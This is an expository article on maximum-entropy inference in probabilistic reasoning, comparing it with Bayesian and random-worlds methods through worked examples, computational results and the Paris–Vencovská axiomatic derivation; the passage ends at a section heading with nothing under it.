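# Maximum-entropy inference for commonsense probabilistic reasoning, compared with Bayesian priors and random-worlds counting

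## Why a few known probabilities do not settle a question

A few known probabilities are usually consistent with many different assignments of probability to everything else. Maximum-entropy inference selects the one that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts permit. The underlying mathematics goes back to nineteenth-century physics. In the 1980s logicians and artificial intelligence researchers adopted the method as an account of commonsense reasoning under uncertainty, where it has two main rivals. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a probability distribution chosen in advance and updates it on what is known. A reasoner who counts worlds considers every way a population could be and calculates the share in which the statement at issue is true.

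An example from Grove, Halpern and Koller's *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* shows why such a method is needed. Suppose a reasoner knows that at least 70% of birds fly and that at most 20% of things are yellow, and wants to know how likely a yellow bird is to fly. Any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with this information, although 70% or a little more may seem natural. Suppose there are 100 birds, of which ten are yellow and 75 fly. The 75 fliers could all be among the 90 birds of other colours, so that no yellow bird flies, or all ten yellow birds could fly along with 65 of the others. Raising 70% to 99% would not help, because yellow birds might make up less than 1% of birds, and it is possible that none of them fly.

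### Atoms, probability functions and knowledge bases

A proposition is a statement that is true or false, and a basic proposition is one not built from others. An atom is a conjunction that includes, for each basic proposition, either that proposition or its negation. The two basic propositions "it is a bird" and "it flies" give four atoms: bird and flies, bird and does not fly, not a bird and flies, not a bird and does not fly. Adding "it is yellow" doubles the number to eight, and n basic propositions give 2^n atoms. Exactly one atom is true of any creature.

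A probability function assigns each atom a probability, and these sum to 1. The probability of any other statement is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which it is true. For example, the probability of "it flies" is the probability of "bird and flies" plus that of "not a bird and flies". The values on the atoms therefore determine the function uniquely (Landes 2015, *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*).

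The reasoner's information is represented by a knowledge base, which lists all the constraints on probabilities that the reasoner starts with. In the simplest and most studied setting, the constraints are linear, meaning that each one compares a weighted sum of probabilities with a number. The statement "the probability of flying, given that it is a bird, is at least 0.7" constrains a ratio, but Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, make such constraints linear by multiplying both sides by the denominator. If a is the probability of "bird and flies" and b is the probability of "bird and does not fly", the constraint becomes a ≥ 0.7(a + b), which simplifies to 3a ≥ 7b.

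Plenty of functions meet that constraint. Here are two:

| Atom | Birds common | Birds rare |
|---|---|---|
| bird, flies | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| bird, does not fly | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| not a bird, flies | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| not a bird, does not fly | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| *Probability of flying, given bird* | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| *Probability of flying* | 0.60 | 0.28 |

A reasoner who knows only the rule about birds has no logical reason to prefer either column, so they cannot say whether a creature of unknown kind probably flies.

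### Bounds instead of answers

In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) worked out in general what follows from a few probabilities alone. He started with modus ponens, the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q, and let the two premises be merely probable. "If P then Q" here is false only when P is true and Q is false. The premises' probabilities then set bounds on the probability of Q, which is at most that of "if P then Q" and at least the sum of the two premises' probabilities minus 1.

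Suppose P has probability 0.8 and "if P then Q" has probability 0.9. The conditional fails only in the atom "P and not Q", so that atom has probability 0.1, and "P and Q" has the remaining 0.7 of P's probability. The two atoms in which P is false share the other 0.2, but the premises do not determine how it is divided between them. The probability of Q can therefore be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. The gap between the bounds always equals the probability that P is false, so it disappears when P is certain.

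Nilsson saw some merit in the gap between the bounds. Having good reason to think that a treatment works in half of all cases differs from having no justified belief about it. A single figure of 0.5 could stand for either state, whereas bounds of 0 and 1 represent only the second. But the bounds are often too wide to use. Halpern and Koller give the example of a reasoner who knows that at least 90% of birds fly and asks about red birds. Nothing suggests that redness matters, yet strict entailment yields no informative conclusion about them. A doctor choosing a treatment needs more than that, at least under standard decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

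One can represent what is known by the whole set of probability functions that fit the known probabilities, and still choose a single function from that set when a question needs an answer. In *Book reviews* (1996), Dubois considered the set a more natural representation of uncertain knowledge than a single function, and praised the logician Jeff Paris for arguing for the choice of one function more convincingly than others usually did.

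Paris and his collaborator Alena Vencovská called a rule for taking that step an inference process. For every consistent knowledge base, an inference process picks one of the probability functions that fit it. Maximum entropy is such a rule. The entropy H of a probability function is minus the sum of p ln p over the atoms, with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. It is largest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one atom has all the probability. For four atoms the largest value is ln 4, about 1.39. In the table, the "birds common" function has entropy 1.35 and the "birds rare" function 0.87. In Nilsson's example, dividing the remaining 0.2 equally between its two atoms gives an entropy of 0.94, while assigning it all to one of them gives 0.80. The equal division has the maximum entropy, so Q gets probability 0.8, halfway between the bounds.

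Centre of mass is another inference process, which averages evenly over all the probability functions that fit the knowledge base. If the knowledge base contains only the constraint that "p and q" has probability 1/3, maximum entropy and centre of mass both give the three remaining atoms 2/9 each, as symmetry would suggest. On other knowledge bases, they give different results.

### Belief and frequency

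The bird example began with a frequency, the share of birds that fly, and moved to a probability about a single bird. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) explain the difference in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* with a doctor and a patient named Eric, who has jaundice. The statement "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" is true or false of a given hospital, depending on how many of its jaundiced patients have the disease. If the doctor gives a probability of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis, that number is a degree of belief, which describes the doctor's uncertainty about whether Eric has the disease rather than a fact about the hospital.

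The axioms of probability allow the doctor to know the statistic and still believe anything about Eric. Most people think the belief should follow the statistic, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule was to find the narrowest class that contains the individual and has suitable statistics, and adopt its frequency. If we have statistics on birds but none on yellow birds, we use the frequency for birds when reasoning about a yellow bird. But an individual can belong to several classes whose statistics conflict, with none narrower than the others. This is one reason Bacchus and colleagues wanted a more systematic method.

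In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris (2014) firmly maintains that the numbers maximum entropy produces in the setting he and Vencovská studied are degrees of belief, not estimates of an objective probability that the reasoner has failed to observe. He thinks critics who judge them as estimates have misunderstood the method.

### Where the question came from

Nilsson and Paris both came to the problem through expert systems, programs that answer questions using rules obtained from human specialists. MYCIN, an early one, gave medical consultations, and PROSPECTOR advised on mineral exploration. The specialists' rules were seldom certain, so the programs needed a way to combine them. Nilsson judged that many programs still relied on ad hoc techniques with little theory behind them.

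In a short autobiography for the British Academy, Paris recalls with some irony that in the mid-1980s he and his collaborators at Manchester planned to extract a great deal of knowledge from medical experts and have a computer do the experts' job, "thus making most of the medical profession redundant". They soon became disheartened, but kept the plan's underlying idea that an agent has a limited stock of explicit knowledge and completes it by some further process. He and Vencovská set the expert systems aside and asked what that process would have to be like to be sensible. They began collecting requirements and found, to their surprise, that only maximum entropy met them all.

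### Three ways of answering

The function of greatest entropy, which is the most even one that fits the knowledge base, gives the yellow bird a 0.7 probability of flying. Nothing in the knowledge base links colour to flight, so they are independent under this function, and a yellow bird is as likely to fly as any other. "At least 70%" becomes exactly 70% because any higher figure would make the function less even.

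A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the evidence, and conditions it on the evidence by keeping only the cases where the evidence holds and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Here the prior has to range over something that can make "at least 70% of birds fly" true or false, such as the possible proportions of flying birds. A distribution over the eight atoms is not enough, because no single atom makes the rule true or false. The reasoner discards the proportions below 0.7, rescales the probabilities of the rest and takes the average proportion. If every proportion was equally likely at first, the answer is 0.85 for a bird of unstated colour, but an answer for a yellow bird needs further assumptions about how flight varies with colour. Bacchus and colleagues remark that there is relatively little consensus on how to choose a prior, and that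 Bayesians usually treat the choice as subjective.

The random-worlds method starts from a population of N individuals. A world is a complete description of which properties each individual has. The method considers only the worlds consistent with the knowledge base, treats them as equally likely, and sets the degree of belief in a statement to the fraction of them in which it is true. Suppose there are ten birds, including Tweety, and at least seven fly. There are 176 ways to choose which birds fly under this constraint, and Tweety flies in 130 of them, a fraction of 0.74. With 100 birds and at least 70 flying, the fraction drops to about 0.71, and it approaches 0.7 as the population grows. The method takes this limit as its answer because the reasoner rarely knows N but often knows that it is large. Learning that Tweety is yellow doesn't change the result, because every pattern of flight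 is compatible with the same number of permitted colourings. The entropy calculation also gives 0.7, and Grove and colleagues proved that the two methods agree for constraints of this kind.

A smaller problem shows the disagreement more clearly. If we know only that the probability of p is at most 0.3, what value should we give it? With one basic proposition there are two atoms, p and not-p, so the probability of p determines the whole probability function, and every value from 0 to 0.3 satisfies the constraint. One might choose the top of the range, the middle, or some other point. The choice is difficult partly because the constraint has two readings. It could limit the reasoner's own degree of belief, or it could describe how often something happens, and a good answer under one reading may be a poor one under the other.

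### Everything the reasoner knows

These answers are defensible only if the knowledge base holds everything relevant that the reasoner knows. Someone who also knows that most of the yellow birds nearby are day-old chicks would be foolish to say 0.7, but the mistake would be leaving that fact out of the knowledge base. In *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994), Paris calls this requirement the Watts Assumption, and the chapter *Principles of Uncertain Reasoning* bases its appeal to common sense on it. If the knowledge base contains all the expert's knowledge, the expert should reach conclusions from it by reasoning that people generally accept as correct, since the expert has nothing else to draw on.

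Bacchus and colleagues also assume that the knowledge base contains everything the reasoner knows. This justifies weighting all worlds equally, because any reason to favour some worlds would already be in the knowledge base. They adopt a rich formal language partly to make the assumption reasonable. A Bayesian can instead put background knowledge into the prior without stating it as a constraint. But for a fair comparison of the three methods, the prior has to represent the reasoner's position before learning any of the relevant facts, and those facts have to be written in the knowledge base.

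The assumption is hard to meet in practice. Paris grants that people cannot write down everything they know, and that this is a serious objection to everyday use of maximum entropy. He also admits that he has no precise rule for deciding what is relevant. He leaves information about his dog out of a problem about throwing a polyhedron, but can justify this only by a gut feeling. When an answer conflicts with common sense, he advises re-examining the knowledge base, or possibly the method.

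The assumption also makes the answers provisional, unlike Nilsson's bounds. New constraints can only shrink the set of probability functions that fit, so a conclusion that held for all of them still holds. But a single answer that relied on having no information about chicks can change completely once that information is added to the knowledge base.

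## Writing the knowledge as constraints and computing the maximum-entropy answer

To compute a maximum-entropy answer, the reasoner lists the atoms and writes each known statement as a linear equation or inequality in their probabilities. It then finds the probability function with the greatest entropy that satisfies these constraints, and adds up the probabilities of the atoms in which the query is true. For a conditional query, such as how likely a bird is to fly, it divides the probability of being a bird that flies by the probability of being a bird.

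### Statements as equations

If p has probability 0.3, the probabilities of the atoms in which p is true must add up to 0.3. Multiplying both sides of P(A | B) = r (the probability of A given B is r) by P(B) gives P(A and B) − r·P(B) = 0. In this equation, an atom's coefficient is 1 − r if A and B are both true, −r if B is true and A is false, and 0 if B is false.

*A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (Topolnicki and Skibiński, 2026) describes a Python library, ProbabilityIter, that automates this step. Each statement a user enters becomes one row of a matrix with a column for every atom. Contradictory statements produce a system with no solution, and users have to check for that themselves.

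Clearing the denominator makes the equation also hold when B has probability 0, whatever r is. This rarely matters, because the maximum-entropy function gives an atom probability 0 only if every function that satisfies the constraints does. The slope of −p ln p is infinite at p = 0, so moving a little probability onto an atom with probability 0 always raises the entropy.

### Why there is only one solution

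If two probability functions satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does any mixture of them. The functions that satisfy the constraints therefore form a convex set. Entropy is strictly concave, which means that the entropy of an even mixture of two different functions is greater than the average of their entropies. If two different functions tied for the greatest entropy, their even mixture would satisfy the constraints and have more entropy than either, which is impossible. So only one function can have the greatest entropy.

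This argument holds only if the set of allowed distributions is convex. Grove and colleagues note that knowledge bases containing "or" can have several solutions, though they expect such cases to be rare in practice. For example, if a reasoner knows only that p has probability either 0.3 or 0.7, the two candidates have the same entropy and no mixture of them satisfies the constraint.

### One factor for each constraint

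Lagrange's method turns a maximisation under constraints into a set of equations. Call the atoms' probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let cⱼᵢ be the coefficient of atom i in constraint j, which requires the weighted sum to equal bⱼ. The method adds each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number λⱼ (its multiplier), and does the same with a multiplier u for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

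−ln pᵢ − 1 + u + λ₁c₁ᵢ + λ₂c₂ᵢ + … = 0

Solving for pᵢ puts the sum into an exponent, and an exponential of a sum is a product. With xⱼ standing for e^λⱼ, the result is

pᵢ = (1/Z) · x₁^c₁ᵢ · x₂^c₂ᵢ · …

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each constraint thus contributes one number x, and an atom's probability depends only on the power to which it raises each of these numbers. Where an atom's coefficient is 0, the factor is 1 and the constraint leaves that atom's weight alone.

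*Geometry of maximum-entropy proofs* (Porta Mana, 2017) explains why the multipliers can be found by minimising ln Z − (λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …) without constraints. This function is bowl-shaped and has one variable per constraint, where the original problem had one per atom. Its slope in the direction of λⱼ is the current value of constraint j minus the required value, so a program can adjust the multipliers until every slope is zero.

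Statisticians call a function of this product form a log-linear model. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) notes that the solution cannot in general be expressed directly in terms of the given probabilities, so most problems need numerical search.

A certainty, such as "all patients with hepatitis have jaundice", forces the probability of some atoms to zero, which no finite multiplier can do. The simplest approach is to remove those atoms first and apply the product form to the rest. An inequality either holds as an equality at the solution or has no effect, in which case its factor is 1.

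### Three worked examples

The first knowledge base contains only P(p and q) = 1/3. The atom "p and q" has coefficient 1 and the other three have 0, so the four weights are x, 1, 1 and 1, and Z is x + 3. Setting x/(x + 3) to 1/3 gives x = 1.5 and Z = 4.5. Each of the other atoms gets 1/4.5, or 2/9. These four probabilities determine the answer to every query. For instance, p has probability 5/9, and q given p has probability 3/5.

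*What You See Is What You Get* derives the equal shares from symmetry alone. Exchanging the three atoms in a cycle leaves the knowledge base unchanged, so any sensible rule must treat them alike. Schramm and Greiner (1995), in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning on Probability Models*, give a test that a program can apply to the matrix of constraints. If reordering the columns and then the rows gives back the same matrix, the atoms that changed places must have equal probabilities. Maximum entropy always respects these equalities, and it also determines probabilities in cases where symmetry cannot.

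The second example is one of them. Its only known statement is P(fly | bird) = 0.8. The coefficients are 0.2 for a bird that flies, −0.8 for a bird that does not, and 0 for the two atoms without birds. The ratio of the first weight to the second is x^0.2 / x^−0.8 = x, which must equal 0.8/0.2 to satisfy the rule, so x = 4. The weights are then 1.32, 0.33, 1 and 1. They sum to 3.65, and birds account for 1.65 of that, so P(bird) = 0.452.

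The rule doesn't specify how common birds are, so the probability of 0.452 for "bird" comes from how evenly each group splits between fliers and non-fliers. For a split with entropy H, e^H can be read as an effective number of alternatives, which is 2 for an even split and less for a lopsided one. Creatures that are not birds split evenly, so they count as 2 alternatives. Birds split 80–20, which has entropy H(0.8) = 0.50, so they count as e^0.50 = 1.65. The odds on "bird" are therefore e^H(0.8)/2, or 0.82 to 1. If the rule's figure were 50% instead of 80%, the probability of "bird" would be 1/2, and at 100% it would be 1/3.

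Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, regards this behaviour as a defect. In his example, Mr Holmes knows only the probability u that his daughter will phone him if she hears the burglar alarm. Maximum entropy then gives the probability that a burglary sets off the alarm as 1/(1 + 2u^u(1−u)^(1−u)), which is 0.452 again when u is 0.8. Lukasiewicz finds it highly counter-intuitive that the daughter's habits should affect the alarm's reliability. The dependence disappears once Holmes adds a figure for that reliability, but the objection holds until then. As later sections explain, other methods give different answers to the bird rule, and people who read such rules as causal statements will object most to the maximum-entropy answer.

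The third example, from Grove and colleagues, extends the case of Eric, the jaundiced patient in a hospital where 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. It adds that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice and that 25% of patients have blue eyes. The first addition makes two of the eight atoms impossible. The 80% rule gives the factors 1.32, 0.33 and 1, as it did for birds. The eye-colour constraint gives blue-eyed atoms a factor of 1/3 and the others a factor of 1.

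| Atom | Factor from the 80% rule | Factor from eye colour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hepatitis, jaundice, blue eyes | 1.32 | 1/3 | 0.125 |
| hepatitis, jaundice, other eyes | 1.32 | 1 | 0.374 |
| no hepatitis, jaundice, blue eyes | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0.031 |
| no hepatitis, jaundice, other eyes | 0.33 | 1 | 0.093 |
| neither illness nor jaundice, blue eyes | 1 | 1/3 | 0.094 |
| neither illness nor jaundice, other eyes | 1 | 1 | 0.283 |

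Eric's jaundice determines which atoms matter for a query about him, but not their probabilities. The four atoms with jaundice have a total probability of 0.623. Those that also include hepatitis total 0.498, so the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is 0.498/0.623, or about 0.8. Those with both hepatitis and blue eyes total 0.125, so the degree of belief that he has both is about 0.2.

The table also gives any patient about whom nothing else is known a 0.623 probability of jaundice, although the knowledge base has no figure for it. Under the rule that hepatitis always brings jaundice, patients without jaundice cannot have hepatitis, while patients with jaundice may or may not have it. This extra possibility makes the odds on jaundice 1.65 to 1. The 62% figure would be absurd as a guess about a real hospital. A doctor who has any idea of the true rate should add it to the knowledge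 base, which would not change the two answers about Eric.

### Independence by default

The answer 0.2 is the product of 0.8 and 0.25, so eye colour and hepatitis are independent here, as colour and flight were for the yellow bird. No constraint mentions eye colour together with either of the other properties, so in the product form every weight in the table is a number that depends on the illness multiplied by a number that depends on eye colour. Blue eyes are therefore a third as probable as other colours in every pair of rows.

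Schramm and Greiner draw a diagram that shows such independences before any calculation. It has a node for each basic proposition and a line between two nodes if some constraint mentions both. If every path from X to Y passes through Z, then X and Y are independent given Z, meaning that once we know whether Z is true, learning X does not change the probability of Y. Lukasiewicz proved that this holds even when the constraints are intervals instead of exact numbers. Two propositions joined by a line may be dependent. In the first example, learning p raises the probability of q from 5/9 to 3/5.

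Schramm and Greiner apply the diagram to a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in separate groups fails when they are combined. Suppose c is more probable than not given a, and also given b. The axioms of probability do not guarantee that c is more probable than not given both, though most people would conclude that it is. They construct a probability function in which c has probability 7/13 given a, 7/13 given b, and 1/6 given both. In the diagram for this knowledge base, c lies between a and b, so maximum entropy makes a and b independent given c, and this reversal cannot occur. If both conditional probabilities are 0.7, solving for the factors gives c a probability of 0.76 given both.

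Maximum entropy's default independence assumptions depend entirely on which propositions share a constraint, which is a poor guide to causal relationships. For example, a single rule that gives the probability of an effect for each combination of two causes puts both causes in the same constraint, so maximum entropy may make them dependent.

### The cost of the calculation

Topolnicki and Skibiński calculate that one probability function over 34 propositions would take up more than 100 gigabytes of memory, because the number of atoms doubles with each basic proposition. Their library lets users declare some statements certain, which removes atoms, just as the hepatitis rule removed two of eight. It then finds one function that satisfies the constraints and gives every remaining atom a positive probability, and improves it step by step by following the slope of the entropy. Searching over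 multipliers instead would involve far fewer variables, but computing Z would still require summing over all the atoms.

Maung and Paris (1990), in *A note on the infeasibility of some inference processes*, observed that a wide class of inference processes is computationally infeasible if the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true, so better programming will not remove the difficulty altogether. A single statement known with certainty can be so complicated that no known method quickly finds an atom in which it is true, and the maximum-entropy answer gives probability only to such atoms.

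Singh and Vishnoi (2013), in *Entropy, Optimization and Counting*, traced the difficulty to counting. They considered sets of objects made from m elements, such as the ways of linking all the points of a network without forming a loop, where we know only how probable each element is. The maximum-entropy function can then be described with only m factors, even if there are too many objects to list. Finding these factors requires Z, a weighted count of the objects. Singh and Vishnoi proved that a fast method of approximate counting yields a fast method of approximating the maximum-entropy function, and the reverse. Fast counting methods exist for loop-free linkings. For the ways of pairing off all the points in a general network, no fast method was known in 2013, even for approximate counting. Their result required that the given probabilities not be too close to the extremes that the objects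 allow. *Maximum Entropy Distributions* (2017) removed that condition in bounding the size of the multipliers needed for a close approximation.

*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (2018) describes a setting for analyzing arguments that support or attack one another. In this setting, a program can quickly find the maximum-entropy probability of each argument without building the whole probability function. Queries that join arguments by "and" are then easy, because the answer is a product of these probabilities. Arbitrary queries remain intractable even then, since one can use them to count the solutions of a logical formula.

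Practical problems are often easier, because each constraint usually mentions only a few propositions. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, uses a diagram linking propositions that share a constraint to build what he calls an objective Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each proposition given its neighbours in the diagram. In one example, q has probability 0.9, "if p then r" is certain, and "p or q" has probability at least 0.95. The full table has eight entries, but p separates q from r in the diagram, so five numbers are enough: the probability of q, the probability of p when q is true and when it is false, and the probability of r when p is true and when it is false. The saving grows quickly with the number of propositions, provided the diagram stays sparse.

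*Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (Weitkämper, Avila and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to build a stroke-recognition system from published statistics, without access to patients' records. The statistics cover the symptoms of 900 patients with a first stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply) and those of 3,854 other people. When the statistics give only the rate of each symptom among stroke patients, maximum entropy makes the symptoms independent given a stroke. Weitkämper and colleagues could therefore write one short rule per symptom in ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic rules, and use it to compute the probability of a stroke from the symptoms.

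Their source also reported which symptoms occurred together, so the default assumption of independence can be checked. For someone with limb weakness and impaired speech but no other symptom, the rules based on overall symptom rates imply a 0.45 probability of a stroke or TIA. Separate rates for TIAs, minor strokes and major strokes give 0.41, and the observed combinations give 0.35. (The program with separate rates omits sensory symptoms after a TIA, and including them lowers 0.41 to 0.40.) Assuming independence therefore gave a somewhat higher probability than using the observed combinations.

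One step in the model does not follow from maximum entropy. The survey of people without strokes asked about facial palsy and impaired speech in a single question, and 1% said yes. Weitkämper and colleagues treated the two symptoms as independent, with a probability of 0.5% each, and attributed this to the maximum-entropy principle. But the constraint involves both symptoms, so maximum entropy divides the 1% equally among the three atoms in which at least one symptom is present, as in the first example. Each symptom then has probability 0.67%, and the two occur together in 0.33% of people without a stroke, compared with 0.0025% under independence. With that correction, the pair of symptoms would be much weaker evidence of a stroke.

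## The common-sense principles that leave only maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy answer needs a justification beyond being computable. In *A Note on the Inevitability of Maximum Entropy* (1990), Paris and Vencovská listed requirements that a sensible inference process ought to meet, none of which involves entropy, and proved that maximum entropy is the only process that meets them all.

### The principles

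N denotes an inference process and K a knowledge base. N(K) is the probability function that N assigns to K, and N(K)(θ) is the degree of belief that this function gives to the statement θ. The sign ∧ means "and", and K₁ ∪ K₂ is the knowledge base that contains all the constraints of K₁ and K₂.

| Principle | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Only the content of the knowledge matters, not its wording. | If the same functions satisfy K₁ and K₂, then N(K₁) = N(K₂). | "p has probability 0.3" and "not-p has probability 0.7" lead to the same beliefs. |
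| Renaming | The atoms' names do not matter. | N(σK)(σθ) = N(K)(θ) for any reshuffling σ of the atoms. | If we know only that exactly one of three horses will win, each gets 1/3. |
| Irrelevant information | Facts about unrelated matters make no difference. | N(K₁ ∪ K₂)(θ) = N(K₁)(θ) if K₂ shares no basic proposition with K₁ or θ. | Adding a rate for blue eyes to the 80% rule about birds leaves "bird" at 0.452. |
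| Obstinacy | Learning what one already believes changes nothing. | If N(K₁) satisfies K₂, then N(K₁ ∪ K₂) = N(K₁). | Someone who gives heads 1/2 does not move on hearing that heads is at least as likely as tails. |
| Relativisation | Once the probability of φ is fixed, knowledge about cases where φ is false has no bearing on cases where it is true. | If K₁ fixes P(φ) and otherwise concerns only cases where φ is true, and K₂ only cases where it is false, then N(K₁ ∪ K₂)(θ) = N(K₁)(θ) for any θ that implies φ. | If 30% of patients have jaundice, smoking rates among the other 70% do not affect the chance that a jaundiced patient has hepatitis. |
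| Open-mindedness | Nothing gets probability 0 unless the knowledge forces it. | N(K)(θ) > 0 if some function that satisfies K gives θ a positive probability. | Knowing only that "p or q" is certain, one cannot rule out that both are true. |
| Continuity | A slight change in what is possible changes beliefs only slightly. | If the sets of functions that satisfy K₁, K₂, … converge to the set for K, then N(K₁), N(K₂), … converge to N(K). | Moving the probability of "p or q" from 0.8 to 0.801 barely moves p. |
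| Independence | If nothing known links a and b when c is true, they are independent given c. | If K consists of P(c) = γ, P(a ∧ c) = αγ and P(b ∧ c) = βγ, then N(K)(a ∧ b ∧ c) = αβγ. | If 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis and 50% have a fever, the chance that a jaundiced patient has both is 40%. |

Landes states the theorem with six of these principles as premises, leaving out equivalence and open-mindedness. Equivalence holds automatically because Landes defines an inference process on sets of probability functions, and two wordings of the same knowledge pick out the same set. Open-mindedness follows from the other six, since they leave only maximum entropy, which satisfies it.

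Renaming covers any reshuffling of the atoms, not only exchanges of basic propositions, so "p and q" may change places with "p and not-q". This is how the equal treatment of atoms enters the theory. Critics have tied maximum entropy to the principle of insufficient reason, which gives two events the same probability whenever no reason favours either, and which leads to paradoxes when the possibilities form a continuum. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris answers that his principle applies only when some reshuffling turns the knowledge base into itself, which anyone can check. He considers this version of the principle beyond criticism.

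Obstinacy has met more resistance. A reasoner who knows nothing about a coin gives heads probability 1/2, and so believes that heads is at least as likely as tails. If the reasoner adds that belief to the knowledge base, the probability of heads must lie between 1/2 and 1, and critics think 3/4, the midpoint of that range, is a better answer than 1/2, its endpoint. Paris replies that someone who knows nothing about either horse in a two-horse race already believes that the first is at least as likely to win as the second, and that it would be odd to bet differently after merely acknowledging this.

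Continuity requires that a small change in the set of probability functions satisfying the constraints cause only a small change in the inferred probabilities. A small change in a constraint's numbers can change that set a lot. For example, 0.001·P(p) = 0.0003 fixes P(p) at 0.3, but changing both numbers to 0 removes the restriction, and the maximum-entropy value of P(p) jumps to 0.5. Maximum entropy does not violate continuity in this case, because the set of permitted functions also changes sharply.

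### What the theorem covers

The theorem holds for a finite propositional language and knowledge bases whose permitted functions form a set that is non-empty, convex and closed (it includes its boundary). Consistent linear constraints, whether equations or "at most" inequalities, always produce such a set.

The result does not cover some strict inequalities. If we know only that P(p) is less than 0.5, we can always raise the entropy by moving P(p) closer to 0.5, so no permitted function has the greatest entropy, as Halpern and Koller point out for this case. The result also does not cover statements of independence, because "p and q are independent" means P(p ∧ q) = P(p)·P(q), which multiplies two unknowns. The functions that satisfy this equation do not form a convex set. For example, suppose p and q are independent with probability 0.1 each in one function and 0.9 each in another. The even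 mixture gives each proposition probability 0.5 but gives "p and q" 0.41, where independence would need 0.25.

Paris reports that he and Vencovská extended the result beyond linear constraints, to much more general knowledge bases, in *Common Sense and Stochastic Independence* (2001). *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (2015), which carries their approach over to groups of reasoners, allows any closed convex set in its mathematics. But it holds that the philosophical justification applies most clearly to linear equations, which is roughly the original restriction.

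### From the principles to entropy

One way to get from requirements like these to a logarithm is to study exchanges, which move probability from some atoms to others without breaking a constraint. For the rule that 80% of birds fly, let x, y and z be the probabilities of "bird, flies", "bird, does not fly" and "not a bird, flies". An exchange can take five units from z if it adds four to x and one to y. Probability can also move freely between the two atoms without birds.

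At the function of greatest entropy, no small exchange raises the entropy. The slope of the entropy along an exchange is minus the sum of ln p over the atoms, with each term weighted by the units its atom gains or loses. Setting the slope to zero and taking exponentials gives a condition on products of probabilities. For the birds, the condition is x⁴y = z⁵, which the values computed earlier, 0.362, 0.090 and 0.274, satisfy. Because entropy is strictly concave, a function with positive probabilities that meets the condition for every permitted exchange has the greatest entropy.

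So the task is to show that any process N that obeys the principles passes the test.

Obstinacy lets us consider one exchange at a time. Suppose N selects a function for K, and we then add constraints that forbid every exchange except one. The selected function satisfies the added constraints, so N must select it again.

The simplest exchange moves probability between two atoms. Swapping these atoms leaves the knowledge base unchanged, so they have equal probability by the renaming principle. This equality is the product condition for a one-for-one exchange.

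The independence principle is needed when two atoms exchange probability with two others. If K fixes P(c), P(a ∧ c) and P(b ∧ c), the probabilities of the four cases where c is true can change only by moving equal amounts from "a without b" and "b without a" to "both" and "neither", or the reverse. Independence requires that P(both) × P(neither) = P(a without b) × P(b without a). By renaming, any four atoms can take these roles, and by relativisation, the remaining atoms don't affect the result.

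We can build longer exchanges from these. Suppose a₁, a₂ and a₃ trade against b₁, b₂ and b₃. Consider a larger problem with one more atom, c, in which a₁ and a₂ can trade against b₁ and c, while c and a₃ can trade against b₂ and b₃. Both trades are two for two, so a₁a₂ = b₁c and ca₃ = b₂b₃. Multiplying the equations and cancelling c gives a₁a₂a₃ = b₁b₂b₃. By obstinacy we may fix c at the probability it already has, and by relativisation we may ignore it. With suitable numbers in the larger problem, this leaves the original one.

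The bird example has one more difficulty, because its exchange takes several units from the same atom. Adding three unrelated propositions splits every atom into eight parts. The parts are equal by the renaming principle, and they still add up to the atom's old probability because the new propositions are irrelevant. The exchange can now take one unit from each of five parts of z and give one unit to each of four parts of x and one part of y. This is an ordinary five-for-five exchange, so (x/8)⁴(y/8) = (z/8)⁵, which simplifies to x⁴y = z⁵.

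The 80% rule also requires x = 4y, which gives z = 3.03y. The other atom without birds also has probability z, so the four probabilities add up to 11.06y. Birds account for 5y of that, so their probability is 0.452, which is the maximum-entropy figure, derived here without any maximisation. The result for exchanges whose units are not in whole-number ratios follows by continuity.

### Shore and Johnson, and Csiszár

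John Shore and Rodney Johnson had published a derivation in 1980, with requirements that resemble these. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list them as five axioms. The result should be unique. Permuting the states should not matter. Treating separate subsets of states separately or together should not matter, and neither should treating independent systems separately or together. Without any information, the answer should be the uniform distribution. (Shore and Johnson left this last axiom implicit.)

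Shore and Johnson's permutation axiom matches Paris and Vencovská's renaming principle, and their subset axiom is close to relativisation. But Shore and Johnson also assumed that the reasoner picks whichever distribution maximises some function, and asked only which function. Paris stresses that he and Vencovská assumed only that the reasoner makes some choice.

Any rule that picks the unique maximum of a fixed function obeys obstinacy, because the best point of a set is also the best point of any subset that contains that point. Shore and Johnson assumed a rule of this kind, so they did not need obstinacy as a separate principle, while Paris and Vencovská had to state and defend it. The assumption also excludes rules like centre of mass from the start, because they average instead of maximising.

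Imre Csiszár also avoided the assumption, independently, in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991). The paper characterises maximum entropy by one set of axioms and least squares, which minimises squared errors, by another. The comparison shows that the axiomatic method does not always lead to maximum entropy.

### What the rival processes give up

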